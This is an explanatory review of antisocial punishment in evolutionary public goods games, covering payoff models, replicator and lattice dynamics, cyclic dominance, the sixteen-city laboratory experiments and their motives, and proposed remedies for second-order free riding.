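# Antisocial punishment in evolutionary public goods games, and whether cyclic dominance can overcome it

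## The public goods game, punishment and how strategies spread

The public goods game is a model of cooperation in groups. Each member of a group decides whether to pay into a common pool, the pool grows by a fixed factor, and every member receives an equal share, including those who paid nothing. The group earns most when everybody pays, but each member earns more by keeping their money and still taking a share of what the others pay in. Economists run the game in laboratories with real payments. Evolutionary game theorists use equations and simulations of the game to study how behaviour spreads through a population when individuals imitate those who are successful.

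Punishment is one of the best-known remedies. If contributors can pay to fine non-contributors, holding back may stop being profitable. But non-contributors can also pay to fine contributors, and some people in laboratory experiments do. Theorists call this antisocial punishment. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) point out that most models of punishment excluded it from the start. In their own model, which allows every possible strategy, antisocial punishment can undermine cooperation.

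Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, use a single model to study whether punishment still supports cooperation when both cooperators and defectors can punish. They also study whether cooperation, if it fails under these conditions, can recover when the competing strategies beat one another in a circle, as rock, paper and scissors do. The definitions below follow theirs.

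### The game and its payoffs

Let G be the size of the group and r the multiplication factor, by which the pool grows. Each contribution is 1 unit. With G = 5 and r = 3, if all five players contribute, the pool of 5 becomes 15 and each gets back 3, a net gain of 2. If one of them defects, the pool of 4 becomes 12 and everyone gets 2.4. The defector gains the full 2.4, while each contributor has a net gain of 1.4 after subtracting the 1 unit contributed. If nobody contributes, everybody gets 0.

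A player who contributes one unit gets back r/G of it, here 0.6, and so loses 1 − r/G, here 0.4, whatever the others do. When r is between 1 and G, each contribution leaves the contributor worse off but the group as a whole better off, which makes the game a social dilemma. When r is greater than G, the contributor gets back more than the unit they put in, and the dilemma disappears.

Punishment adds two quantities, the fine β that a punished player loses and the cost γ that the punisher pays. There are four strategies. Cooperators (C) contribute and defectors (D) do not, and neither punishes. Punishing cooperators (P_C) contribute and fine both kinds of non-contributor. Antisocial punishers (P_D) contribute nothing and fine both kinds of contributor. Szolnoki and Perc define β and γ as maxima per group. A player loses the full β only if all G − 1 other members punish, and a punisher pays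 the full γ only if all of them are targets. Other models define the fine and cost per act of punishment, so their values need converting before comparison. In the table, n is the number of contributors in the group (C and P_C together), p the number of punishing cooperators and q the number of antisocial punishers.

| Strategy | Payoff from one group |
|---|---|
| D | rn/G − βp/(G − 1) |
| C | rn/G − 1 − βq/(G − 1) |
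| P_D | rn/G − βp/(G − 1) − γn/(G − 1) |
| P_C | rn/G − 1 − βq/(G − 1) − γ(G − n)/(G − 1) |

In a group of one defector and four punishing cooperators, with r = 3, β = 1 and γ = 0.4, the defector collects 2.4 and loses the full fine of 1, which leaves 1.4. Each punishing cooperator also collects 2.4, but contributes 1 and loses a quarter of γ punishing the defector, which leaves 1.3. The fine makes defecting worse than contributing, which would have left the defector with 2. Yet the defector is still the richest member of the group, so anyone who copied the highest earner would copy the defector. If the defector also punishes the contributors, becoming an antisocial punisher, it loses another 0.4 and ends with 1.0, while each of the four contributors loses another 0.25 and ends with 1.05.

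The table also shows how the two kinds of punishment offset each other. Take a player who chooses between C and D with the same companions either way. Contributing pays better if

β(p − q)/(G − 1) > 1 − r/G,

where p and q now count the punishers among the companions. Each antisocial punisher cancels one prosocial punisher exactly. With the numbers above, p has to exceed q by more than 1.6, so a player with one antisocial punisher in the group needs three punishing cooperators there before contributing becomes the better choice.

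### How strategies spread

In these models, a strategy spreads because others copy the successful players who use it or, in the biological interpretation, because those players leave more offspring, rather than because players calculate which strategy is best. Traulsen and Hauert (2008) review several ways of modelling this process in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*.

For a very large population in which groups form at random, the standard tool is the replicator equation,

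dx/dt = x(π − π̄),

where x is the share of a strategy, π its average payoff and π̄ the average payoff of the whole population. A strategy that earns more than average grows, and one that earns less shrinks. With only cooperators and defectors the payoff gap is always 1 − r/G, so in the example the share of cooperators obeys dx/dt = −0.4x(1 − x). A population that starts half and half has fewer than 2 per cent cooperators left after ten units of time.

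The Moran process, borrowed from population genetics, includes chance, which the replicator equation leaves out. At each step, one individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces a random member of the population, whose size N stays constant. A single mutant whose strategy is as good as the others takes over the whole population with probability 1/N. In versions with mutation, a copy occasionally adopts another strategy at random. If mutations are rare enough, each mutant's strategy either takes over or vanishes before the next mutation, so the population almost always has only one strategy. Modellers can then use the rates at which strategies replace each other to calculate the fraction of time the population spends with each one. That fraction depends on which mutations can occur. Modellers usually let any strategy mutate into any other with equal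 probability, but García and Traulsen (2012) found less cooperation, including in a model of punishment, when they tried other reasonable assumptions in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*.

Simulations on networks mostly use imitation of a neighbour. The program picks a player X and one of X's neighbours, Y, at random and adds up what each earns. Y then adopts X's strategy with the Fermi probability, a formula from statistical physics:

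W = 1 / (1 + exp[(Π_Y − Π_X)/K]).

Here Π_X and Π_Y are the two total payoffs and K is the noise in the decision. If K is close to 0, Y copies X whenever X earns more and never otherwise. If K is very large, Y copies X with probability close to 0.5 whatever the payoffs. Szolnoki and Perc set K = 0.5. At that value Y copies a neighbour who earns 1 unit more with probability 0.88, and one who earns 1 unit less with probability 0.12.

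The same rule works in a population without a network, where the formula for the probability of takeover is exact. With G = 5, r = 3 and a high noise of K = 10, which makes imitation very careless, an unprotected cooperator among 99 defectors is still at a disadvantage. Its descendants take over with a probability of about 0.06 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a neutral mutant.

### Well-mixed populations and lattices

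Who meets whom matters as much as the rule for copying. In a well-mixed population, each player's companions are drawn at random from an infinite population, so contributors and defectors face the same mix of companions on average (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013, *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*). The condition for contributing then becomes β(x_PC − x_PD) > 1 − r/G, where x_PC and x_PD are the population's shares of P_C and P_D. If all four strategies start with equal shares, the left side is zero and the outcome depends only on the private loss. This agrees with the result Szolnoki and Perc give for the well-mixed case, where both contributing strategies win if r exceeds G and both non-contributing ones win if it does not. But if the population already consists almost entirely of punishing cooperators, the left side is close to β, and in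 the example a rare defector earns less than everyone else whenever β exceeds 0.4.

In a structured population, players interact with and imitate only their fixed neighbours. The usual choice is a square lattice, a grid whose opposite edges are joined so that no player is at a border. Each player has four neighbours and forms a group of five with them. The player also belongs to the four groups centred on those neighbours, and so plays five games at once and adds up the payoffs. Real social networks do not look like this, but the lattice treats every strategy alike and isolates the effect of having a limited and stable set of partners.

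As a result, cooperators can survive where they would die out in a well-mixed population. They form clusters in which they benefit from one another's contributions, an effect called network reciprocity. With r still at 3 and no punishment, a cooperator on a straight front between cooperators and defectors earns 5.8 from its five groups, because most of its companions also contribute. The defector facing it earns only 4.2, so cooperators advance. But the front does not stay straight. The first cooperator to take a site beyond the line has defectors on three sides and earns 2.2, while the defector beside it, which now touches two cooperators, earns 5.4. Copying then favours defection. A lone defector deep inside a cooperative cluster does better still, earning 12 while each of its neighbours earns 8.8.

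Which tendency wins depends on r. On the square lattice with K = 0.5, Szolnoki and Perc report that cooperators survive without any punishment at r = 3.8, well below the well-mixed threshold of r = G = 5, but die out at r = 3.0. The noise K also matters somewhat. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, found that with groups of five, the r that cooperators need to survive falls steadily as K approaches zero. In games between pairs on the same lattice, some noise helps cooperators, and the threshold returns to the well-mixed value, r = G, at both extremes of K. They attribute the difference to shared membership in groups of five, which connects players who are not neighbours.

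How far network reciprocity applies to people is less certain. *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* (Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi, 2019) reports that experiments seem to confirm the models' simple rule that cooperation spreads if its benefit outweighs the cost of cooperating with all one's neighbours. However, the participants did not imitate neighbours who earned more, which is the mechanism in the models. It is therefore an open question how much of the results from lattice models carries over to people, who may decide in some other way.

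### Cyclic dominance

When two strategies compete, one often displaces the other, but with three or more there may be no overall winner. Strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, which is called cyclic dominance. It occurs among strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. A strain that produces a toxin kills a sensitive strain, an immune strain that makes no toxin outgrows the producer, and the sensitive strain outgrows the immune one. In evolutionary games, such a cycle can also arise from the payoffs without being written into the rules. For instance, the option of staying out of a public goods game for a small fixed income creates a cycle with cooperators and defectors.

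Suppose a well-mixed population plays rock-paper-scissors, with a payoff of 1 for a win and −s for a loss. The replicator equation has a balance point where one third of the population plays each strategy. Away from that point, the shares oscillate, because a common strategy helps the one that beats it to spread. Whether the oscillations die down depends on s. If R, P and S are the shares playing rock, paper and scissors, the logarithm of their product changes at the rate (1 − s)[1 − 3(RP + PS + SR)], and the square bracket is never negative. So if a win adds more to the payoff than a loss takes away (s < 1), the product grows until the shares are equal, and the population spirals in to the balance point. If s = 1, the product never changes and the shares circle for ever. If s > 1, the population spirals outwards, and almost everybody plays rock, then almost everybody paper, then almost everybody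 scissors.

Chance makes this worse for small populations. Even at s = 1, random fluctuations eventually eliminate two of the three strategies. Traulsen and Hauert give a critical population size for the Moran process, N = 2 + 42/(w(1 − s)), where w is the strength of selection. With w and s both at 0.5, a population drifts on average towards losing strategies if it has fewer than 170 members, and towards a balance of all three if it has more. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, observed persistent cycles when people played the game in laboratory groups with random pairing, where classical game theory predicts pure randomising.

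*Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, 2014) reviews many simulations in which the three strategies replace one another across a lattice in moving fronts and spirals. Different regions are at different stages of the cycle, so on a large enough lattice the oscillations average out and the overall shares stay constant. A few permanent links between distant players bring the global oscillations back, and with enough such links they grow until only one strategy remains.

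In a cycle of three strategies, making one strategy invade faster increases the constant share of the strategy that invades it. Suppose A invades B at rate 2, B invades C at rate 1, and C invades A at rate 1.5. The shares are constant when each strategy's gains equal its losses, which gives A a share of 2/9, B 3/9 and C 4/9. A is the least common strategy even though it invades fastest. If A's rate rises from 2 to 3, its share falls from 22 to 18 per cent and C's rises from 44 to 55 per cent, because a faster A reduces B, the only strategy that invades C.

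Tainaka (1993), in *Paradoxical effect in a three-candidate voter model*, gave an early demonstration that pressure against one competitor in a cycle can help it. Voters on a lattice of 160 by 160 sites supported one of three candidates, and candidate 1 won voters from 2, 2 from 3, and 3 from 1. Tainaka then added a hostile press that turned supporters of candidate 3 directly into supporters of candidate 1. Candidate 3 gained support as the pressure rose. Once the pressure passed about 0.41 on Tainaka's scale, however, candidate 2 disappeared, which ended the cycle, and further pressure reduced candidate 3's support.

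The rule also works in reverse, when a species is weakened. Avelino, de Oliveira and Trintin (2019), in *Predominance of the weakest species in Lotka-Volterra and May-Leonard implementations*, halved the rate at which one of three species takes its prey. In the equations, the weakened species and its prey then each make up 40 per cent of the population, and the weakened species' predator makes up 20 per cent. Simulations on a lattice of a million sites agreed closely. In a variant where a killed individual leaves an empty site behind, the pattern is similar but less clear, and if the handicap is mild, the weakened species' prey slightly outnumbers it. On small lattices, the weakened species was no longer the most likely survivor. This happened below a side length of about 30 sites in one setting and about 110 in another with more movement. Liao, Miano and colleagues (2020), in *Survival of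 the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions*, report the same kind of outcome in three strains of *E. coli* that they engineered to attack one another in a circle.

All these studies set the rates by hand or by genetic design and then change one of them. In a game with punishment, the rates depend on r, β and γ, and changing γ can change more than one rate because both kinds of punisher bear this cost. We can use the rule to predict who gains from more costly punishment only if we know how much each rate has changed.

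## How often people punish contributors in experiments

The models let non-contributors fine contributors because some people do so in laboratory experiments. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) made the broadest measurement of how common this is. They ran the same public goods game with 1,120 university students in sixteen cities, from Boston to Muscat. They chose students of similar age and background so that differences between cities would not simply reflect who took part.

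### Sixteen cities

Each participant joined a group of four and received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common project. Every token in the project earned 0.4 tokens for each member, so r was 1.6 and G was 4. If everybody contributed everything, each member earned 32 tokens, while a free rider among three full contributors earned 44. Groups stayed together for ten periods without punishment and ten with it. In the punishment version, participants saw what the others had contributed and could assign each of them up to ten deduction points. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Participants did not learn who had punished them.

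Under these rules, someone who contributes all 20 tokens earns 12 fewer than if they had contributed nothing. Four deduction points also take away 12 tokens, so giving them to a free rider cancels the gain from free riding. If a full contributor receives them instead, the loss from contributing doubles to 24 tokens.

Herrmann and colleagues classified each act of punishment by comparing the target's contribution with the punisher's. They counted it as punishment of free riding if the target had contributed less, and as antisocial if the target had contributed the same or more. The antisocial category therefore includes more than the models' antisocial punishers (P_D), who contribute nothing. For example, it includes a participant who gives 15 tokens and punishes someone else who gave 15, so the laboratory figures do not measure the share of P_D players in a population.

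Participants punished free riders in every city, and the amounts differed only weakly between cities (p = 0.059). Antisocial punishment also occurred everywhere, but its level varied far more. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham. In Muscat, Athens and Riyadh, participants punished people who had given at least as much as they had about as harshly as free riders. The table lists the cities from the least antisocial punishment to the most, with average contributions out of 20 tokens.

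| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
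| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

The three cities with the most antisocial punishment are the only ones where the average contribution was lower with punishment than without it, although these drops are not statistically significant. Across all sixteen cities, the rank correlation between antisocial punishment and contributions in the punishment game is −0.90. Low contributions in Muscat and Minsk do not seem to come from a general unwillingness to cooperate, since students there gave about as much as those in St. Gallen without punishment.

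Antisocial punishment appears to reduce cooperation mainly by making the punishment of low contributors less effective. In most cities, people who were punished after giving less than their group's average gave more in the next period. But the more antisocial punishment a city had, the smaller this increase was for each point of punishment received (a rank correlation of −0.87). The payoffs would lead one to expect this, because a free rider has little reason to start contributing if contributors lose money too. The direct effect on the victims is less clear. Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013), in *Homo homini lupus?*, a review of antisocial punishment, note that in twelve of the sixteen cities people who received it did not go on to contribute less. Punishing contributors may even help in some cases. *The social benefits of "anti-social" punishment* reports that it can sustain cooperation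 when people who cooperate only if others do use it against people who cooperate unconditionally.

The pattern also holds among groups in the same city, which rules out some explanations based on national differences. With city averages held constant, groups averaging one more point of antisocial punishment contributed 1.26 tokens less per head in periods two to ten. Still, causation probably runs both ways. Students in cities where antisocial punishment was later common already contributed less in the first period of the punishment game, before anyone had used a deduction point. Either they expected the punishment, or some existing difference produced both the low contributions and the punishment.

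### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues compared students' punishment decisions with two national indicators. One measures civic norms, using World Values Survey data on how strongly people condemn tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The other measures the rule of law, including the quality of courts, police and contract enforcement. Students from countries with weaker civic norms and a weaker rule of law punished contributors more. Those from countries with stronger civic norms also punished free riders more harshly, but the rule of law was not significantly associated with punishment of free riders. The researchers concluded that informal punishment works best alongside effective formal institutions and does not substitute for them.

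The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the regressions suggest. They include 19,850 opportunities to punish, but each indicator has only one value per country, so sixteen cities in fifteen countries supply at most fifteen values. The standard errors account for dependence within a group of four but not within a country, so they probably overstate the precision of the estimates. It is also unclear what causes what. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers, in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, note that antisocial punishment is also more common in countries with lower GDP, and ask whether a habit of punishing contributors might itself weaken the rule of law, or whether something else causes both. Yong (2008), in *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, a news article about the study, reports that the economist Herbert Gintis linked low antisocial punishment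 to democracy, but notes that China is an exception, since Chengdu is among the cities with the least.

### Later evidence on the pattern

Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran a similar game in Southern Europe and again found that antisocial punishment harmed cooperation. In a second game, where the smallest contribution in the group determined everyone's return, punishment raised contributions substantially and participants used it less. So the harm depends on the game as well as on the culture. One possible reason is that in the second game, people gain nothing by giving more than the others, and a free rider lowers everyone's return.

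*Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* compared Indian and American participants in a two-player game in which one player could steal from the other. Americans very rarely punished a partner who had not stolen. Indian participants did so about ten times as often. When a theft did not leave them poorer than the thief, Indian participants punished thieves and honest partners at statistically indistinguishable rates.

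Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, ran the most recent of these experiments at the University of York between August 2023 and November 2024. They used nearly the same game as Herrmann and colleagues, over fifteen periods. Punishment of people who gave less than the group average cost its targets about five times as much as punishment of everyone else. This agrees with the low level of antisocial punishment found in Nottingham fifteen years earlier. But the experiment covered only one country, and neither it nor the other two retested the full ranking of cities or its link with civic norms.

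*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) reports a two-player experiment that controlled how many of the partners cooperated. Antisocial punishment became more common as cooperation did, the reverse of the pattern across cities. The paper suggests that antisocial punishment may cause low cooperation in some societies, rather than result from it. The two-player game also differs from the one played in the cities because nobody in a pair can free ride on punishment by others.

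Antisocial punishment occurs regularly even where it is relatively low. In *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004) reanalysed two American experiments and an influential earlier one by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. They counted punishment of the highest contributor in each group, regardless of who did the punishing. Measured in money, this made up 18 per cent of all punishment in the American experiments and 32 per cent in Fehr and Gächter's when groups stayed together.

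In one of the American experiments, the option to punish raised average contributions from 4.75 to 6.93 out of 10, but participants earned 2.6 per cent less than those without it, because fines and the cost of imposing them outweighed the gain. Cinyabuguma and colleagues estimated that if nobody had punished the top contributors, participants would have earned 0.3 per cent more than those who could not punish. They assumed that a punished contributor gives less for only one period, so punishing top contributors may have reduced earnings by more than they estimated.

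### Revenge

Revenge has the most evidence of the motives that researchers have suggested. A participant who has lost tokens for free riding does not know who took them, but can guess that it was a contributor. Herrmann and colleagues found that people punished contributors more after receiving more punishment in the previous period. The effect was clear in seven cities, weaker in two, and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the other seven.

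Cinyabuguma and colleagues tried to estimate how much of this punishment was retaliation. In the two American experiments, people who had been punished in the previous period accounted for 70 to 73 per cent of the money spent on punishing top contributors, and for 52 to 57 per cent of the separate acts. But in the shorter experiment, participants punished a given companion 14.5 per cent of the time. If they did so independently of one another, about 37 per cent of all participants would have been punished in any period, so a good part of the 52 per cent could be coincidence. Comparing fixed and changing groups gives better evidence of retaliation. When Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups every period, which makes it hard to hit back at the right person, the share of punishment aimed at top contributors fell from 32 to 8.5 per cent. In another version, where no two participants ever met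 twice, it was 12.5 per cent.

Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, made revenge possible by adding a third stage, in which participants learned how many points each of the others had assigned to them and could punish those people in return. Only those who had been punished could act at this stage, so nobody could escape retaliation by waiting until then to punish a free rider. In groups that changed every period, participants retaliated against a quarter of the punishments, and in more than half of those cases they assigned exactly as many points as they had received.

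The larger effect was on people's willingness to punish at all. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, found that contributors punished free riders less when they could expect to be punished in return. Cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than in a game with no punishment. Much of the harm therefore came from the threat of counter-punishment, which a count of the fines imposed would miss.

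The York experiment also had a counter-punishment stage, and the chance to punish raised contributions only slightly and not significantly. People who had punished free riders suffered about as much retaliation as those who had punished contributors. In two of the experiment's four versions, teams of three made each decision together after a minute of online chat, and Kamei and Tabero had two readers classify the reasons the teams gave. Punishment in the first stage was associated with anger at low contributions, and counter-punishment with an emotional reaction to being punished. Chat logs may miss motives that people prefer not to write down, but they agree with the earlier finding of Cinyabuguma and colleagues that participants still punished low contributors in the final period, when it could no longer improve anyone's behaviour. Punishment of top contributors fell in the final period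 of one of those earlier experiments, as one would expect if some of it was meant to deter punishers, but did not fall in the other.

A group might punish members who use punishment to retaliate. Cinyabuguma and colleagues tested this with 128 students at Brown University. After every third period, participants saw how much each person had taken from low, average and high contributors by punishing them, and could punish that person in response. Taking a dollar from a top contributor cost the punisher 25 cents and then drew 17 to 19 cents of punishment from the punisher's own group. Taking a dollar from a low contributor drew only 6 or 7 cents of punishment. By the last period nobody punished top contributors. But people who had been fined for free riding used the new stage to punish those who had fined them. The published version, *Can second-order punishment deter perverse punishment?* (Cinyabuguma,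 Page and Putterman 2006), reports that the gains in contributions and earnings were small and not significant.

Revenge cannot explain all antisocial punishment, because Bryson and colleagues found some in the first period of the sixteen-city data, before anyone had something to avenge. Someone seeking revenge targets people who punish, and would spare cooperators who never punish if they could tell the two apart. The antisocial punisher in the models fines both. The models therefore describe unprovoked hostility to contributors better than they describe retaliation, which seems to be the more common of the two in the American and British experiments.

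### Spite, rank and resentment

Some people may punish in order to come out ahead of others. Punishers usually spend 1 token to make the target lose 3. In a group of four, a punisher therefore gains 2 tokens relative to the target but loses 1 relative to each of the other two members. The average earnings of these three members fall by 1, the same amount as the punisher's own. Such punishment helps someone who wants to beat a particular rival, but not someone who compares themselves with the group average.

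Experimenters can test whether people punish to improve their relative earnings by changing the price of punishment, and Sylwester and colleagues review several such experiments. If the punisher loses as much as the target, punishment no longer closes the gap between them. In a Swiss experiment, antisocial punishment disappeared at that price. In another, with Dutch speakers from around the world, it made up 28 per cent of all acts of punishment at the low price and 18 to 22 per cent at equal cost. It was still 13 per cent when punishers lost three times as much as their targets, which leaves them further behind. American free riders punished contributors just as much whatever the price. Competition for relative earnings explains some antisocial punishment, and in some populations perhaps most of it, but people who pay 3 to take away 1 must have another motive.

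Sylwester and colleagues propose that people punish contributors to gain status. They see punishment as a form of aggression that raises the punisher's rank, and argue that it benefits people most when their prospects depend more on their rank within the group than on how well the group does. In simulations by Bryson and colleagues, antisocial punishment evolved only when punishers gained more from it than they lost. The researchers infer that the benefit must be status, but the simulations show only that some benefit is necessary. People also cannot gain status in an anonymous game where nobody learns who punished whom. Status can therefore explain punishment in such games only if people bring habits from outside the laboratory that no longer benefit them there.

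The third suggestion is that low contributors resent people who make them look bad. Herrmann and colleagues mention this possibility, and Cinyabuguma and colleagues quote one participant who punished high contributors for being "goody goody". *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, a study of bargaining games with 1,762 adults in fifteen populations, gives indirect support, since people in several populations were willing to punish offers that were too generous. But resentful people should punish the highest contributors most, and in most of the sixteen cities participants spent less on antisocial punishment the more the target had contributed. Herrmann and colleagues read this as a sign that some of the punishment was meant to encourage people to give more. Bryson and colleagues describe a selfish version, in which the lowest contributor punishes the second lowest, apparently to make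 that person contribute more while the punisher continues to free ride.

### Why this matters for theory

Rand and Nowak (2011) explain in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games* that most earlier models left out antisocial punishment because it seemed illogical to spend money attacking people from whom the punisher benefits. Hauser, Nowak and Rand also say, in *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, that it seemed unlikely. But a strategy that looks unreasonable can still spread, and leaving it out partly decides the result in advance, since it is no surprise that punishment favours contributors if it can only hurt free riders. The experiments do not prove that antisocial punishment would survive in the long run, but they removed the reason for assuming that it does not exist.

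Laboratory games can show that a behaviour exists and what happens when the rules change, but researchers disagree about how much more they can show. Games that people play once, or with new partners each time, help to isolate motives because punishers cannot gain later from punishing. In repeated games, groups can settle into habits and players may fear retaliation. Herrmann and colleagues used repeated games because a single round cannot show whether cooperation stays high or low.

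Neither kind of game shows evolution happening. Evolution depends on effects over a lifetime, which Sylwester and colleagues say such experiments cannot capture. Even the effect of punishment on earnings depends on how long the game lasts. In Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, punishment lowered earnings in the early periods and raised them in the later ones. Over all ten periods, participants earned slightly less with punishment (23.74 units per period) than without it (24.48), but a longer game might have reversed the result. Participants also arrive as adults with settled expectations, and no session lasts long enough for successful strategies to replace unsuccessful ones.

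Researchers who defend the experiments do not claim that the experiments reproduce evolution. Sylwester and colleagues see experiments as a way to identify what triggers antisocial punishment in a person, and simulations as a way to study why such a disposition could have spread. Bryson and colleagues stress that participants play for real money and must pass a test of the rules, so confusion is unlikely to explain large differences between cities. Herrmann and colleagues find it useful that participants bring their experience with them, because identical rules then reveal differences in what people have learned to expect elsewhere.

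Rand and Nowak modelled the laboratory game exactly as experimenters run it, with everybody obliged to take part, and let strategies evolve. Evolution never favoured cooperation, and non-contributors who punish contributors were always the most common type. Most people in experiments in Boston or Copenhagen behave quite differently. Rand and Nowak conclude that people's preferences must have evolved under other conditions, and they suggest situations in which people can decline to take part. They also tested this idea in experiments with an opt-out. Their result is equally compatible with a simpler possibility, that people in a laboratory do not copy whoever earns most.

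## Second-order free riders and three proposed ways to stop them

Punishment has a weakness even when nobody punishes contributors. It benefits the whole group by discouraging defectors, but only punishers give up payoff to provide it. A cooperator who never punishes gets the same benefit without that loss, and is called a second-order free rider because the player contributes to the public good but not to its protection. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishment as a public good in its own right, which non-punishing cooperators can exploit. The problem is easiest to see in a population of only defectors (D), cooperators (C) and punishing cooperators (P_C).

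### How punishment erodes

Suppose the population is well mixed, with shares x_D, x_C and x_P. The fine β and the cost γ are again maxima per group. Each player can expect A = (r/G)(G − 1)(x_C + x_P) from the other members' contributions. The average payoffs are

π_D = A − βx_P, π_C = A + r/G − 1, π_P = A + r/G − 1 − γx_D.

So P_C always earns γx_D less than C. Without antisocial punishers, the earlier condition for contributing to earn more than defecting becomes βx_P > 1 − r/G.

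Suppose a population starts with 80 per cent P_C, 10 per cent C and 10 per cent D, again with G = 5, r = 3, β = 1 and γ = 0.4. Defectors earn 1.36, punishing cooperators 1.72 and cooperators 1.76. Punishment leaves defectors with the lowest payoff, so they die out. But while they remain, cooperators earn 0.04 more than punishing cooperators and become more common relative to them.

Once the last defector has gone, punishers have no one to punish, so C and P_C both earn 2 and imitation no longer favours either. Their shares then change only by chance (neutral drift), and a single cooperator in a population of M players has a 1/M chance of replacing all the punishers. If mutation occasionally produces a defector, punishing it lowers the punishers' payoff, which slightly favours C.

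Rare defectors can spread only once the share of P_C falls below (1 − r/G)/β, here 40 per cent. With 30 per cent P_C and 70 per cent C, a rare defector earns 2.1 while everyone else earns 2. As defectors spread, punishers lose more payoff by punishing them. By the time the population has 50 per cent D, 35 per cent C and 15 per cent P_C, defectors earn 1.05, cooperators 0.8 and punishing cooperators 0.6. The punishers disappear fastest, which leaves the remaining cooperators unprotected, and eventually everybody defects and earns nothing.

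Punishment may take a long time to erode in a large population, but once cooperation collapses, it cannot recover unless something else changes. A single punishing cooperator among defectors gets back 0.6 from its own contribution but loses 1 by contributing and 0.4 by punishing, for a net payoff of −0.8.

### Punishing those who do not punish

One answer is to fine cooperators who fail to punish. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed that once most people follow a rule that requires them to punish everyone who breaks it, including those who fail to punish, a small minority of dissidents cannot displace the rule.

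The reason is that punishment can sustain a rule whether or not the rule helps anybody. Suppose everybody in a population performs some act that costs 0.5 and fines anyone who does not. A lone dissident saves 0.5 and loses β, so the rule persists whenever β is greater than 0.5. This is true whether the rule requires people to contribute to a common pool or to throw the same amount of money into the sea. The duty to punish survives in the same way, because someone who neglects it saves at most γ and loses β.

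This explains how a rule persists but not how it starts, since the first punishers would have to fine nearly everyone they met. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) raises two further difficulties. People may punish defectors but not non-punishers, which makes them third-order free riders, and the same problem recurs at every level. Also, if everybody contributes, nobody has a reason to punish, so cooperators who would never punish look exactly like those who would and can increase by drift.

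### Leaving the game

Another proposal is to let people stay out of the game. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) presents a model of this in which nobody can punish. N randomly chosen players are invited to a public goods game. Loners decline and take a fixed payoff σ. The S players who accept share the pool, so a defector earns r/S times the number of contributors, and a cooperator earns 1 less. If only one player accepts, there is no game and that player also gets σ. The loner's payoff is greater than the 0 each player earns in a group of defectors, but less than the r − 1 each earns in a group of cooperators.

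Cooperators, defectors and loners now beat one another in a cycle. Defectors do better than cooperators when most people cooperate. When most people defect, loners do better because σ is positive. When loners are common, few players take part and groups are small, so cooperators beat both loners and defectors. With r = 3, for example, a contributor in a group of two gets back 1.5 for each unit contributed, which is a net gain.

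In such a pair, a defector still earns 1 more than its cooperating partner, but cooperators can earn more than defectors on average. Two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 0, and in a mixed pair the cooperator earns 0.5 and the defector 1.5. If pairs form at random from equal numbers of both, cooperators average 1.25 and defectors 0.75. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. For N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, the paper's payoff formulas imply that cooperators earn more than defectors whenever loners make up more than about 46 per cent of the population.

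If r is greater than 2, the population cycles around an equilibrium under the replicator equation. For these values, the equilibrium is 46 per cent loners and 27 per cent each of cooperators and defectors. If r is 2 or less, almost everyone is a loner most of the time, with short bursts of cooperation. Hauert and colleagues found similar oscillations in simulations where players copied anyone who earned more. When players instead switched to the best reply to the current population, the oscillations died down and all three strategies coexisted.

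The cycle keeps cooperation alive, but averaged over time every strategy earns exactly σ, the same as if there were no public goods game. This is why the title refers to the Red Queen, in whose country one has to run to stay in the same place. On a lattice with nine players per game, cooperators survived whenever r was greater than 2 if players could stay out, compared with about 3.9 if the game was compulsory. At low r, however, the population's average payoff was below σ, so people would have been better off without the game.

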